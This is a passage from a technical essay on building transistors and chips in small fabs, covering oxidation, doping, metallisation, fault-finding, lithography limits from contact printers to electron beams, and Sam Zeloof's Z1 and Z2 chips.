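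This calculation is easy to get wrong. Hui and colleagues put their junction at 0.9 µm after 25 minutes at 1,100 °C, but they used 0.3 µm for 2√(Dt) when their own diffusivity and time give 0.42 µm. The correct figure puts the junction at about 1.3 µm. It also lowers the predicted resistance of the doped layer from 4.1 to 2.9 ohms per square, while they measured 5.9. Much of the phosphorus may not have been electrically active, or the supply at the surface may have run down. A fab should therefore put a plain test wafer through the furnace with every batch and measure its resistance with a four-point probe, which passes current between two outer needles and measures the voltage between two inner ones.

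Phosphorus also spreads sideways, by about 0.7 times the junction depth according to the rule of thumb the Berkeley students use. With a 0.8 µm junction, the source and drain each extend about 0.55 µm under the gate. Each window also gained half a micrometre in the acid, so a gap drawn 10 µm long ends up about 8 µm long, and one drawn 2 µm long would close completely.

### The second oxidation

Next, students use steam to grow 200 nm of oxide over the sources and drains, which takes about 24 minutes at 1,000 °C. The areas that already have 500 nm gain much less. For them τ is 1.5 hours, so the total growth time in the equation is 1.9 hours, which gives a thickness of about 580 nm. Santa Barbara tells students to expect 600 to 650 nm. The thick field oxide now looks pinkish, and the sources and drains are pale gold.

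All the insulation in this process is grown in the furnace. Other processes have to deposit some of it, because they add layers that wouldn't survive another oxidation. For his second chip, Zeloof bought wafers that already had a gate oxide and a layer of polysilicon, at $45 for 25, and a long steam oxidation would have consumed the polysilicon. Instead of depositing oxide, he used photoresist, baked at around 250 °C into a hard, permanent insulator 1 µm thick. Spun-on glass, a liquid that turns into silicon dioxide when heated, would also work. Either needs only the spin coater and a hotplate, which Hacker Fab prices at $125. A wafer with baked resist on it can't go back into a hot furnace, so all the doping has to come first.

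### The gate oxide

The second mask opens a window over the gap between each source and drain. Students line it up with marks that the first mask left on the wafer and check the result under a microscope before etching. If the pattern is off, they strip the resist and start the layer again. Misalignment is harder to fix after etching because they can't put the removed oxide back.

After the acid clears the window, the wafer gets another piranha clean and a 15-second dip in dilute hydrofluoric acid. It then goes straight into the furnace, this time in dry oxygen, which grows oxide slowly but makes it denser and more uniform. The Santa Barbara process specifies a thickness of 40 to 50 nm, at which the oxide looks tan.

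The Deal–Grove equation is less reliable here because thin dry oxides grow faster than it predicts. Hui and colleagues calculated 87 nm for their gate oxide but measured 109 nm, and another dry layer was 31% thicker than calculated. The Alberta calculator includes a recommendation to use a different model for thin dry oxides. A fab with one furnace can instead oxidise a few scraps of wafer for different times and plot thickness against time.

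Contamination does the most harm at this stage. According to the University of Illinois, sodium and similar metals get into the quartz parts of a furnace easily and are almost impossible to remove. Illinois keeps nitrogen flowing through its furnace even when the furnace is idle, so that room air can't drift into the hot tube. Zeloof suggests adding a few percent of hydrochloric acid to the water that supplies the steam for the thick oxide, because chlorine traps ions of these metals.

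### Contacts and metal

The third mask opens holes over the sources and drains so that metal can reach them. The oxide there is a little over 200 nm thick, and the acid takes about two and a half minutes to etch through it, including the 20% margin. Resist protects the gates. Santa Barbara calls this etch an extremely critical step because any oxide left in a hole will block the current.

The fourth mask shapes the aluminium by lift-off. Students pattern the resist first and soak it in toluene so that its top edge overhangs. They dip the wafer in dilute acid once more to clean the contacts, put it in an evaporator, and pump out the air to a few billionths of atmospheric pressure. A heated piece of aluminium evaporates and coats everything with 300 nm of metal, but the overhang breaks this film at the edges of the resist. Acetone then dissolves the resist and carries off the metal on top of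 it, leaving aluminium only where the resist had openings. A fab can also coat the bare wafer with aluminium first, pattern resist on top, and etch away the unwanted metal in phosphoric acid at 50 °C, as Zeloof does.

The less accurately the layers are aligned, the further the gate metal must overlap the source and drain. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes a $3,000 projector that aligns layers to within 5 µm. A gate made with it would need about 5 µm of overlap at each end.

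The evaporator is one of the most expensive tools in the process. Hacker Fab estimates that one costs $15,000 to build, more than three times the combined cost of the Toronto furnace, the spin coater, the hotplate and the projector. The alternative is sputtering, in which charged gas atoms knock metal off a target. Hacker Fab's sputtering system costs about $18,400, including $11,400 for pumps and a pressure gauge. A poor vacuum is easy to detect because it leaves oxygen in the metal film, which raises the film's resistance. Zeloof's evaporated aluminium has twice the resistivity of the pure metal, but this makes little difference on a small chip.

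If the contacts don't conduct well, students heat the wafer again. The Berkeley group used 20 minutes at 400 °C. The aluminium reacts with the last traces of oxide underneath it and makes a better connection. But too much heat lets the aluminium dissolve silicon and push down through the junction, which is one reason to make the source and drain fairly deep.

### Testing and finding faults

A curve tracer sweeps the voltage between source and drain, measures the current, and repeats this for several gate voltages. A good transistor gives a family of separate curves that rise and then level off. Hacker Fab uses an $800 instrument for this and a $15,800 probe station to hold the needles. Zeloof started with sharp tweezers. Transistors should be tested in the dark because light frees electrons in silicon. The leakage current in Zeloof's second chip rose about a hundredfold in ordinary room light.

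Santa Barbara's transistors may well conduct with no voltage on the gate. Textbook values give a threshold of about −0.5 V for a 45 nm oxide on such a lightly doped p-type wafer, assuming the same trapped charge as in the earlier PMOS example. Sodium lowers the threshold further, by about 0.2 V for every 10¹¹ ions per square centimetre. A negative voltage on the wafer helps to turn the transistors off, but a wafer with about 20 times as much boron would work better, raising the threshold to around +0.3 V.

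| What the curve tracer or microscope shows | Fault | Usual causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moves after heating with a voltage on the gate | Sodium in the gate oxide | Dirty quartz, fingerprints, impure chemicals | New quartz parts, chlorine during oxidation, or PMOS |
| Current flows into the gate, and changing the gate voltage barely affects the curves | Shorted gate | Dust or a pinhole in the thin oxide | Cleaner wafer before gate oxidation |
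| Current flows both ways between source or drain and the wafer, instead of one way as in a diode | Source or drain shorted to the substrate | Aluminium pushed through the junction, a contact hole off the edge of the doped area, or too strong a dopant | Less heat after metal, deeper junction, wider margins |
| Little current, or none until the voltage reaches a volt or so | Blocked contact | Oxide left in the hole | Longer etch, acid dip just before metal, heating to 400 °C |
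| Neighbouring transistors conduct to each other | Unwanted channel under the field oxide | Positive charge in the oxide over lightly doped p-type silicon | More boron in the wafer, or PMOS |
| Ragged or widened windows, small features missing | Photoresist lifted in the acid | Damp surface, no HMDS, thin resist | Drier wafer, HMDS, thicker resist, longer bake, buffered acid |
| Contact hole partly uncovered, or a strip of gap without gate metal; the transistor is weak or never turns on | Misaligned metal | Poor alignment, too little overlap | Recheck before adding metal, redesign with more overlap |

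The most common fault depends on the process. Leaky and shorted gates were the main problem on Zeloof's first chip, which had metal gates. His second chip used a factory-made gate oxide protected by polysilicon, and its most common fault was a source or drain shorted to the substrate.

Some tests need extra devices on the wafer, such as a capacitor made of metal, oxide and silicon. Its capacitance changes with voltage in a way that depends on the doping of the silicon under the oxide. Maheshwari's *PMOS Process Development Mid-Semester Documentation*, a student report from Hacker Fab, uses this capacitor because the supplier's data sheet for the spin-on dopant doesn't give the surface concentration needed for the diffusion calculation. The report's three capacitors on plain p-type wafers gave roughly the curves that textbooks predict. Testing an n-type region inside such a wafer requires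 a second metal contact on the front, because a measurement through the back also includes the silicon below the region.

Another test raises the gate voltage until the oxide fails. Good oxide withstands about 1 V per nanometre, and one of Zeloof's 25 nm gates failed at 21.7 V. The test destroys the transistor, so it has to be done on a spare. To test a whole circuit, a fab can connect an odd number of inverters in a loop. The loop cannot settle, so it oscillates at a rate that depends on how fast the transistors switch. Zeloof's three-stage loop ran at about 5 kHz, or roughly 33 microseconds per stage. He attributes the low speed mainly to the large gate overlaps that his alignment required.

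### Cutting and connecting the chips

A small fab can cut its wafers without a diamond saw. (100) silicon breaks cleanly along two directions at right angles, so rectangular dies can be snapped off along shallow scratches made with a diamond-tipped scribe. Zeloof scores the wafers with a laser before processing. He first spins on a film of polyvinyl alcohol, a water-soluble plastic, to catch the debris. His first dies measured 5.08 by 3.175 mm, a size he chose to fit a standard 24-pin ceramic package.

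The last step is to connect the metal pads on the die to the pins of the package. A wire bonder presses a fine gold or aluminium wire against each pad and welds it on with ultrasound. Zeloof had no bonder when he made his first chip, but later received one as a donation. Bonding also requires thicker metal. Zeloof uses about 2.5 µm of aluminium for gold wire, eight times the thickness used in the Santa Barbara process, where students only need to touch the pads with probes.

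Someone without a bonder can attach the wires by hand. A commenter on Hackaday describes working under a microscope to stick short lengths of gold wire, which cost about $20 a spool, to the pads with tiny drops of conductive epoxy. The commenter warns that epoxy won't come off the silicon, so a misplaced drop ruins the chip. The method is practical for a test chip with a few large pads, but a processor like the 4004 has 16 connections, and a mistake on any of them could ruin a die that has already passed its tests.

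## Printing the pattern, and what smaller features demand

Photolithography largely sets the feature size of a process. The printing tool also determines how accurately each layer lines up with the ones below it, and how much silicon a fab can pattern in a day. A few thousand dollars now buys a tool that prints 2 µm lines. Below about 1 µm, a better printer is not enough, because furnace doping and acid etching stop working at that size.

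### From contact printing to the stepper

In contact printing, the usual method in early fabs, a technician presses the mask against the photoresist and shines ultraviolet light through it. The mask pattern is the same size as the chip pattern, and one exposure of a few seconds prints the whole wafer. The tool needs little more than a lamp, a microscope and a stage to align the wafer. Gonzalez and colleagues, who describe Hacker Fab's projector, cite a laboratory-built contact printer that can print features of 1 to 2 µm and cost about $12,000 in materials.

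Light spreads after it passes the edge of the mask, so a gap between mask and wafer blurs the pattern. A common estimate of the narrowest printable line is

W ≈ 1.5 × √(λ(g + t/2))

where λ is the wavelength, g the gap and t the thickness of the resist. For 365 nm light and 1 µm of resist, this gives 0.6 µm in perfect contact and 2.9 µm with a gap of 10 µm. One 10 µm speck of dust under the mask can hold it that far off the wafer.

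The pressure of contact also scratches the mask and leaves flakes of resist on the glass, and these faults then print on every later wafer. A technician can avoid this damage by leaving a gap between the mask and the wafer, but can then no longer print the finest lines.

Projection printing puts a lens or a set of mirrors between the mask and the wafer, so that nothing touches the resist. The first widely used projection machines, in the 1970s, printed a whole wafer at full size. The step-and-repeat camera, or stepper, came later in the decade. It projects a reduced image of the mask, typically a fifth or a tenth of full size, onto one small area called a field, then moves the wafer and repeats until it has exposed the whole surface. The reduction makes masks easier to produce, because their features can be five or ten times larger than the chip's. A stepper can also line up each field separately,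 which corrects for a wafer that has stretched or warped in the furnace.

Most industrial fabs now use scanners, which sweep a slit of light across each field instead of exposing it all at once. According to *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, a scanner prints one layer on a 300 mm wafer in about 15 seconds.

Masks are expensive and slow to make, which is a problem for a laboratory that changes its design every week. Maskless projection replaces the mask with the array of tiny tilting mirrors from a video projector. Each mirror sends its spot of light either towards the wafer or away from it, and the user changes the pattern by loading a new image. *A versatile maskless microscope projection photolithography system* (Naiser, Mai and colleagues, 2006) describes such a tool, built from a microscope and a projector with about 786,000 mirrors. The tool printed 3.5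 µm features over a field of 9 mm².

### How fine a lens can print

The standard formula for the narrowest line that a projection tool can print is also the title of ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the line. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist and the angle at which light reaches the mask.

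The Hacker Fab tool uses 410 nm light and a lens with an aperture of 0.25. Gonzalez and colleagues take k₁ as 0.61, the value from the Rayleigh criterion, a rule for when two points of light are just far enough apart to tell from each other:

0.61 × 410 nm / 0.25 ≈ 1,000 nm, or 1 µm

They have achieved 2 µm in practice, which corresponds to a k₁ of 1.2. Slight defocus, thick resist and vibration (which they estimate at no more than 0.62 µm) could each explain part of the difference.

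Industrial tools print much finer lines for a given wavelength and aperture. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* describes a machine with a mercury lamp, 365 nm light and an aperture of 0.65. It prints 350 nm lines as standard and 220 nm lines with special illumination, which lowers k₁ from 0.62 to 0.39. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* describes a machine with 193 nm laser light and an aperture of 0.93 that prints 57 nm lines, for a k₁ of 0.27. The theoretical minimum for evenly spaced lines in one exposure is 0.25.

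With a wider aperture, the image stays sharp over a shorter distance. This depth of focus is roughly λ/NA², which is 6.6 µm for the Hacker Fab lens, 0.9 µm for the XT:400L, and about 0.1 µm for the most advanced lenses that use 193 nm light. A hobbyist can therefore tolerate a bumpy chip or a slightly tilted platform that would ruin a pattern in an industrial machine.

In a maskless tool, the smallest printable feature also depends on the size of each mirror's image. Naiser and colleagues also used a lens with an aperture of 0.25, but each mirror covered a square about 3.4 µm wide on the sample, which accounts for their 3.5 µm limit. Hacker Fab's projector has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a stronger lens, so each pixel is 0.54 µm wide. The smaller pixels reduce the field to 0.6 mm², compared with 9 mm² in Naiser's tool.

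### The $3,000 stepper

In the September 2026 revision of the paper by Gonzalez and colleagues, the tool starts with a Texas Instruments projector kit, which accounts for about $1,000 of the cost. The builders replace its blue LED with a 410 nm one because their resist responds better to near-ultraviolet light. A microscope objective shrinks the image to 1.04 by 0.58 mm. A beam splitter lets a camera image the chip through the same objective, and the user positions the chip under red light, which doesn't expose the resist.

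Three motors move the chip using six brass rods. Steel balls and elastic cord hold the joints together without the slack of ordinary bearings. Magnetic sensors track each motor, and the controller can hold a motor between its normal steps, which in theory lets the platform move in increments of 79 nm. A small pump holds the chip down by suction. The frame is 3D-printed plastic, and the machine fits on a desk.

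To test the platform, the group moved a patterned chip 600 times, by distances from 1 to 250 µm, and measured each move through the camera. They mixed in 52 moves of zero length, which the camera registered as 0.30 µm on average because of measurement noise. The 1 µm moves stood out clearly from this noise. When the group repeated a move, the results varied by about 0.15 µm for short distances and 0.4 µm for 250 µm. The moves were less accurate than they were repeatable, and those of 50 µm or more missed their target by about 2% to 9%, depending on the direction and location. Calibration might remove most of this error because it is repeatable, but the group hasn't tried that.

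A 2% error over the 1.04 mm from one field to the next would be about 20 µm. The platform therefore can't place neighbouring fields accurately by itself, so the software corrects its position using alignment marks. Exposed resist looks slightly different even before development, so the camera can detect marks the tool has just printed. The group's first program confused repeated shapes with one another, and the second missed marks whose colour or brightness varied. They then trained an image-recognition model that finds 85% of the marks, though about 8% of its detections are false. When a chip comes back for its next layer, the software scans it and calculates how far to shift and rotate the new pattern.

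According to the abstract, the positioning system can align features with sub-micrometre precision, but the results give an alignment accuracy of 5 µm for the whole tool, and a designer has to use the 5 µm figure. Misalignment between layers, called overlay error, is normally a small fraction of the feature size. ASML gives an overlay error of 20 nm or less for the XT:400L, about a seventeenth of that machine's standard line width, while Hacker Fab's 5 µm is two and a half times its line width.

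The effect on a circuit is large. Take a metal-gate transistor with a 5 µm gap between source and drain, the shortest gate that Gonzalez and colleagues report. Assume that contact holes and the spaces between wires are 2 µm wide. On each side of the gap, the layout needs:

- 5 µm for the gate metal to overlap the source or drain
- a 2 µm space before the next piece of metal
- 5 µm of that metal before the contact hole starts
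- the 2 µm hole
- another 5 µm of doped silicon beyond the hole

That is 19 µm on each side, making the whole transistor 43 µm long. If the tool could print 1 µm holes and spaces but aligned no better, the transistor would still be 39 µm long. If it kept its 2 µm resolution but aligned to 0.5 µm, the length would fall to 16 µm.

More expensive tools differ from Hacker Fab's mainly in how accurately they align layers. Gonzalez and colleagues compare their tool with the Heidelberg µMLA, a commercial maskless aligner that costs at least $100,000. The Heidelberg prints 1 µm lines, twice as fine as their tool's, but aligns ten times as accurately. The Karl Süss MA6, a professional contact printer, has about the same resolution and alignment as the Heidelberg but needs a mask for every layer.

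### How long the projector takes

Each exposure takes 8 seconds and covers 0.603 mm², so 1 cm² needs about 166 exposures:

100 mm² / (1.04 mm × 0.58 mm) × 8 s ≈ 1,330 s ≈ 22 minutes

A four-mask process would therefore need about an hour and a half of exposure for each square centimetre. The tool only takes samples up to 1 cm square, but with a larger platform, one layer on a 100 mm wafer would take 29 hours at the same rate. These times exclude the moving, focusing and aligning that the tool has to do for every field. ASML rates the XT:400L at 230 wafers of 300 mm an hour, which is about 60,000 times the area per hour.

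The small field also limits each exposure to about 115 transistors at the density of the Intel 4004. A chip the size of the 4004 would need at least 20 fields joined edge to edge on every layer. The software can already divide a large first layer into fields and print them automatically. The group still has to extend this to later layers, where each field must align with both its neighbours and the pattern underneath.

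A fab that wants many copies of one design would do better to use masks. It could spend the 29 hours once, writing a full-size mask with a maskless projector, and then use a contact printer to copy the pattern onto each wafer in seconds. But printing without a mask lets a student correct a mistake and print the new version the same day.

### Writing with an electron beam

An electron-beam writer focuses electrons into a tiny spot and moves it across a resist that reacts to them. Like the projector, it draws its pattern from a computer file and needs no mask. *E-beam Lithography* (Greibe, 2015), a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, gives a spot size of about 4 nm and a minimum line width of about 10 nm. The lines are wider than the spot partly because electrons scatter in the resist and knock other electrons loose. Laboratories often make a writer by adding less than $100,000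 of accessories to a scanning electron microscope, and such machines have produced lines of about 20 nm since at least 1990.

The difficulty is speed. A resist needs a certain dose, or charge per unit area, and the beam can only deliver charge as fast as its current allows:

time = dose × area / current

For a dose of 100 microcoulombs (µC) per square centimetre and a current of 1 nanoamp (nA), 1 cm² takes

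(100 × 10⁻⁶ C/cm² × 1 cm²) / 10⁻⁹ A = 100,000 s ≈ 28 hours

In practice, writing can be even slower. In a test at Georgia Tech, a 2 nA beam wrote circles 50 to 100 nm across at doses of 250 to 400 µC/cm². Exposing a full square centimetre at those settings would take 35 to 56 hours. The machine placed its shots 5 nm apart, so at the lower dose each shot delivered about 390 electrons and the beam made about 32 million shots a second.

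The area in the formula is only the area the beam has to expose, so if contact holes cover 1% of the surface, the exposure time falls from 28 hours to 17 minutes. An operator can also raise the current a hundredfold, but only for coarse shapes, because electrons repel one another and a stronger beam makes a larger spot. For a fully exposed layer with 2 µm features, the cheap projector is about 75 times as fast as the 1 nA beam, so electron beams are worth using only for detail that light can't print.

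### Tennant's law

In the mid-1990s Donald Tennant compared lithography methods and found that finer ones were slower by a steep and fairly regular amount. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives the relationship for tools that write directly on the wafer:

A = k × R⁵

In the relation A = kR⁵, A is the area written per second and R is the resolution. In 1995, k was about 4.3 with R in nanometres and A in square nanometres per second. Halving the line width makes the same area take 32 times as long to write.

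| Line width | Time to write 1 cm², using the 1995 constant |
|---|---|
| 200 nm | 73 seconds |
| 100 nm | 39 minutes |
| 50 nm | 21 hours |
| 28 nm | 16 days |
| 10 nm | 7 years |

The constant has increased since then, so current machines should beat these times. The fifth-power scaling is harder to avoid. Halving the width of a dot means writing four times as many dots to fill the same area, which accounts for part of it. *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* attributes the remaining factor of eight to the randomness of the writing process.

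A dot prints only if enough chemical events, such as the breaking of polymer chains, take place inside it. Electrons arrive at random, so the number of events varies, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, N. Suppose a dot fails when it gets less than half the average number of events. To keep failures down to about one in a billion, that halfway mark has to be six standard deviations below the average:

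N − N/2 = 6√N, so N = 144

A small dot needs 144 events, the same number as a large one. A dot half as wide, in a resist half as thick, has an eighth of the volume in which those events can happen, so the same beam has to stay on it eight times as long.

Industrial photolithography long avoided this penalty because a scanner prints around 10¹¹ dots at once, and its light was bright enough that random variation didn't limit its speed. Such variation now limits the speed of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the newest chips, because their light sources are comparatively weak. Hacker Fab's projector is far from that limit, since an ordinary LED supplies plenty of light for 2 µm features.

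### Using many electron beams

The obvious remedy is to write with many beams at once. This increases the constant in Tennant's law, sometimes enormously, but the exponent is still five.

Mapper, a Dutch company, built a machine with 65,000 beams and installed it at CEA-Leti, a research centre in Grenoble. In a conference paper on the machine, Vergeer gives an initial target of one wafer an hour for the 28 nm generation and reports half a wafer an hour, including overheads. For 300 mm wafers, that is about 350 cm² an hour, nearly 10,000 times the rate of the 1 nA beam in the example above. Optical lithography is still much faster. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 295 wafers an hour for a current ASML scanner, nearly 600 times Mapper's rate.

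Mapper later went bankrupt. According to van Gerven's *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, ASML bought Mapper's intellectual property after the Dutch government, under pressure from the Pentagon, asked ASML to step in. ASML had concluded around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough for volume production. ASML's opinion isn't neutral, because it sold the competing technology, but Mapper also eventually stopped promoting its machine for mass production and marketed it for making chips that were each unique.

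SecureFoundry (2025), a chipmaker in Texas, announced a machine that also has 65,000 beams and uses an architecture first developed in Europe. The company says it patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes and the tool suits nodes from 22 to 65 nm. That is about 310 cm² an hour, close enough to Mapper's rate to be believable. However, the press release doesn't give the line width for that wafer, and the time means little without it because finer lines take longer to write (Tennant's law).

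Multibeam, a company in California, uses fewer beams but gives each one its own miniature column. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, by LaPedus, reports that the new system has about 18 columns and a resolution of 30 nm, and that the company claims ten times the productivity of a single-beam tool. Semiconductor Digest reported that the company had advertised more than 100 times the throughput of conventional machines for an earlier system. The two claims probably use different machines for comparison. A tenfold gain would reduce the 28 hours in the example to just under three hours, and a hundredfold gain to 17 minutes.

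Chipmakers mostly use electron beams to write masks. Spending hours on a mask is practical because a scanner then copies it onto thousands of wafers. Nanoimprint lithography, which presses a patterned mould into the resist, also copies fine detail from a master. LaPedus gives a resolution of 15 nm or better for Canon's nanoimprint machines but identifies overlay as the method's main drawback. Overlay also limits the Hacker Fab tool.

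### What each smaller size adds

A fine pattern in the resist is useful only if the rest of the process can reproduce it in silicon and metal. The table shows when the industry needed each major addition to its equipment. Each row also requires most of the equipment in the rows above it. The boundaries are approximate because companies adopted the tools at different times.

| Feature size | Light source | Printing tool | Main additions |
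|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | Mercury lamp or near-ultraviolet LED | Contact printer or simple projector | Furnace doping, acid etching, evaporated aluminium |
| 1 µm | Mercury lamp, 436 or 365 nm | Stepper | Ion implantation, plasma etching, sputtered metal |
| 350 nm | Mercury lamp, 365 nm | Stepper with an aperture of about 0.6 | Denser plasmas, polishing |
| 130 nm | Krypton fluoride laser, 248 nm | Scanner | Copper wiring, trenches between transistors |
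| 90 nm | Argon fluoride laser, 193 nm | Scanner with a wider aperture | New lenses and resists, tighter alignment |
| 28 nm | Argon fluoride laser, 193 nm | Scanner with water under the lens | Immersion lenses, metal gates with a new insulator |

Going from 10 µm to 1 µm features changes almost every part of the process. In the Santa Barbara process, dopant spreads about 0.55 µm under the gate from each side, so the two sides would meet under a 1 µm gate. An ion implanter avoids most of this spreading. Its voltage sets how deep the dopant goes, its beam current shows how much has gone in, and the wafer then needs only a short heat treatment. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Process Technology*, the industry moved away from furnace doping in the early 1980s because it needed shallower junctions.

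Acid etching fails at the same size, because the half micrometre it adds at each edge would double the width of a 1 µm window. In a plasma etcher, an electric field drives ions straight down at the wafer, so the walls of the hole stay nearly vertical. Metal also needs more care, because steps in the chip's surface can shade parts of the wafer from the evaporating metal. A conference abstract from AVS, a society for vacuum science, describes tiny cracks that this shading caused where aluminium wires crossed the steps. Engineers found ways to make the arriving atoms move around and fill the gaps, and better sputtering equipment also helped.

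By 350 nm, the unevenness of the wafer's surface had become a problem for lithography itself. Every patterned layer adds bumps, and a lens with a depth of focus below 1 µm cannot focus on the high and low parts together. Fabs at first smoothed the surface by melting a glass layer at about 1,000 °C, or by applying a coating of resist or liquid glass and etching it back. According to *The Inception of CMP* (Beyer and Roberts, 2024), etching back liquid glass worked down to about 0.5 µm. Chemical-mechanical polishing, which rubs the wafer against a pad with an abrasive chemical slurry, makes the whole surface much flatter. IBM led its development from the late 1980s, and the Japanese museum's *Usage of chemical–mechanical polishing* dates its general use to the late 1990s.

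Plasma etching had to improve at the same stage. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *High-density plasma etching and CVD* says that deep trenches needed denser plasmas from the 0.35 µm generation onwards. Some of these trenches isolate transistors from one another. Fabs fill them with oxide and then have to polish off the excess, but the trenches take up less room than a thick oxide grown in the furnace.

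The materials changed less than the machines did. Microprocessor Report (1998) reports that chipmakers went from 1 µm to below 0.25 µm with essentially the same materials, and that no new material entered volume production between tungsten in the late 1980s and copper in 1998. Copper became worthwhile because thin wires have high resistance, which slows signals. Copper's resistivity is less than two-thirds of aluminium's, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Adoption of the damascene method to form copper interconnect*.

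Copper is hard to etch with a plasma, and it harms transistors if it gets into the silicon. Fabs therefore etch grooves in the insulator, line them with a barrier, fill them with copper and polish away whatever lies above the grooves. IBM's *Copper interconnects* explains that the company's researchers settled on electroplating to deposit the copper. Electroplating is old and simple, but here it works only with good plasma etching, barrier deposition and polishing.

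The light source also changes, because a mercury lamp can't supply enough light at shorter wavelengths. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N* uses a 248 nm laser with an aperture of up to 0.80 and prints features as small as 110 nm. The next laser, at 193 nm, prints the finest layers of a 90 nm process. To print smaller features, manufacturers put water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the aperture exceed 1, the limit in air, and reach 1.35. At 193 nm, this allows lines as narrow as 38 nm. That is enough for a 28 nm process despite its name, because its most closely spaced wires are about 45 nm wide.

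MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs a 90 nm line on 200 mm wafers, mainly for custom work. It has lithography tools for 365, 248 and 193 nm light, as well as an electron-beam writer. The longer wavelengths are still useful because many layers of a chip have patterns too coarse to need the finest tool. ASML sells mercury-lamp machines alongside its immersion scanners for the same reason (*DUV lithography systems*). A fab that makes only a few chips at 90 nm still needs most of the same equipment as one that makes millions.

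### Where home methods stop

A home chipmaker meets other obstacles before light limits the feature size. Even the 350 nm generation used a mercury lamp. Zeloof made features as small as about 300 nm in the garage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, but both of his well-known chips used a 10 µm process.

A stronger microscope lens alone would improve the Hacker Fab projector's resolution. A common 40× objective has an aperture of 0.65 and could in theory print lines of about 0.4 µm. But the field would shrink to a sixteenth of its area, so 1 cm² would need about 2,650 exposures instead of 166. Each exposure could be shorter because the same light would fall on a smaller area, but the tool would have to move, focus and align for every one. The depth of focus would also fall from 6.6 µm to about 1 µm, roughly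 the thickness of the resist. An industrial lens with the same aperture needs far fewer exposures because its field is about 26 mm wide, a hundred times the width of the microscope's.

Home-built lithography has produced complete transistors at 5 µm, and 2 µm looks possible with thinner oxides and shallower doping. At around 1 µm, the workshop needs both an implanter and a plasma etcher. Hacker Fab already uses a small etcher, but the implanter is a bigger obstacle, since even Stanford's teaching fab relies on an outside firm for implantation.

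Better alignment would probably be the most useful improvement before that point. The Hacker Fab platform already repeats its movements to within about 0.4 µm, so calibration and more reliable detection of the alignment marks might reduce the overlay error to 1 µm without new optics. That would shorten the 43 µm transistor to 19 µm, and if its width shrank in proportion, about five times as many would fit in the same area.

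## What small fabs have produced

Hobbyists and students have made good transistors, simple amplifiers and a few memory cells. The largest circuits from any small fab contain at least 1,000 transistors and come from a compact production line in Japan that costs millions of dollars. No one appears to have reported a working processor from a garage, student laboratory or compact line.

Transistor counts alone are a poor measure of what these projects achieved, because a hundred transistors tested one at a time are much easier to make than a hundred that have to work together. Press reports have often confused the two.

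### Transistors from a kiln

Jeri Ellsworth, an American engineer, made field-effect transistors at home around 2010 and explained the process in a series of videos. Baichtal's *How to Make a Homebrew NMOS Transistor* lists what she used: a kiln, a vinyl cutter, stain remover, a silicon wafer from eBay and Emulsitone, a brand of liquid dopant. The kiln replaced a tube furnace, and the stain remover supplied the acid for etching oxide. The vinyl cutter, a desktop machine that cuts stickers with a small knife, replaced photolithography. A knife can't cut shapes much narrower than a few tenths of a millimetre, so Ellsworth's transistors had to be tens of times larger in each direction than those on a 10 µm chip.

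Branwyn's *Homemade Transistor Demonstration* describes a follow-up video in which she showed the electrical behaviour of a p-channel transistor. She had therefore made both kinds of transistor that CMOS needs, though on separate pieces of silicon. She also built logic gates by joining the transistors by hand with conductive epoxy.

Oxidation and doping had worked with improvised equipment, but these circuits stayed small because every extra transistor meant more wires to glue by hand. Photolithography prints all the wires on a layer in one exposure, however many there are.

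### The Z1 and its 10-volt threshold

Zeloof added photolithography in 2018, as a high school senior working in his family's garage in New Jersey. His first chip, the Z1, has six p-channel transistors with aluminium gates. According to Hackaday, they form two differential amplifiers, circuits that amplify the difference between two input voltages. Zeloof used transistors from the same process to build a guitar distortion pedal and a ring oscillator that blinks an LED.

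These circuits needed one or two 9 V batteries because the transistors' threshold was above 10 V. Most of that probably came from charge in the oxide. Zeloof attributes it to the aluminium gate, but in the earlier worked example, replacing aluminium with p-type polysilicon lowered the threshold by only about 1.1 V. If the gate oxide was 100 nm thick, a 10 V threshold would take nearly 2 × 10¹² trapped charges per square centimetre, almost ten times the amount in that example. Impure chemicals and a home-built furnace could easily have contributed that much. PMOS was a good choice because the transistors still switched despite this charge.

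The cost of Zeloof's garage fab is hard to estimate because he salvaged or built much of the equipment. PC Perspective's *At 22 Sam Zeloof Has Hand Built A 1200 Transistor Chip* (2022) calls an electron microscope the biggest hurdle, and reports that a friend found a broken one that they repaired for about $1,000. Zeloof lists the tools needed for his second process as a hotplate, a tube furnace, a lithography apparatus, an ordinary microscope and a vacuum chamber for depositing metal, with no electron microscope. An electron microscope is useful for studying a chip in cross-section, but an optical one can easily show 10 µm features.

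### The Z2 and its ready-made gates

By 2021 Zeloof, then a senior in college, had made the Z2, an array of 100 n-channel transistors with 10 µm polysilicon gates. Their threshold voltage was 1.1 V, low enough for the 2.5 V and 3.3 V signals of modern electronics. A transistor switched in less than 10 nanoseconds and passed more than four million times as much current when on as when off. With 2.5 V across it in the dark, it leaked 932 picoamps, so 2,300 of them, the number in the Intel 4004, would together leak about 2 microamps.

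The transistors were this good partly because Zeloof bought the most delicate part ready-made. His wafers, from eBay, came coated with about 10 nm of gate oxide under 300 nm of polysilicon, so he did not have to deposit either layer. The factory had covered the oxide with polysilicon while the oxide was still clean, so he could also skip the sulphuric acid and other harsh cleaning steps.

The thin oxide probably lowered the threshold more than the change of gate material did. A given amount of trapped charge shifts the threshold in proportion to the oxide's thickness, so the shift in a 10 nm film is a tenth of that in a 100 nm film. A thin oxide also breaks down at a lower voltage, and Zeloof limited the gate to 8 V.

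Starting with finished gate material forced him to change the order of the process. He couldn't grow the usual thick field oxide without consuming the polysilicon, so he used the polysilicon itself to block the dopant:

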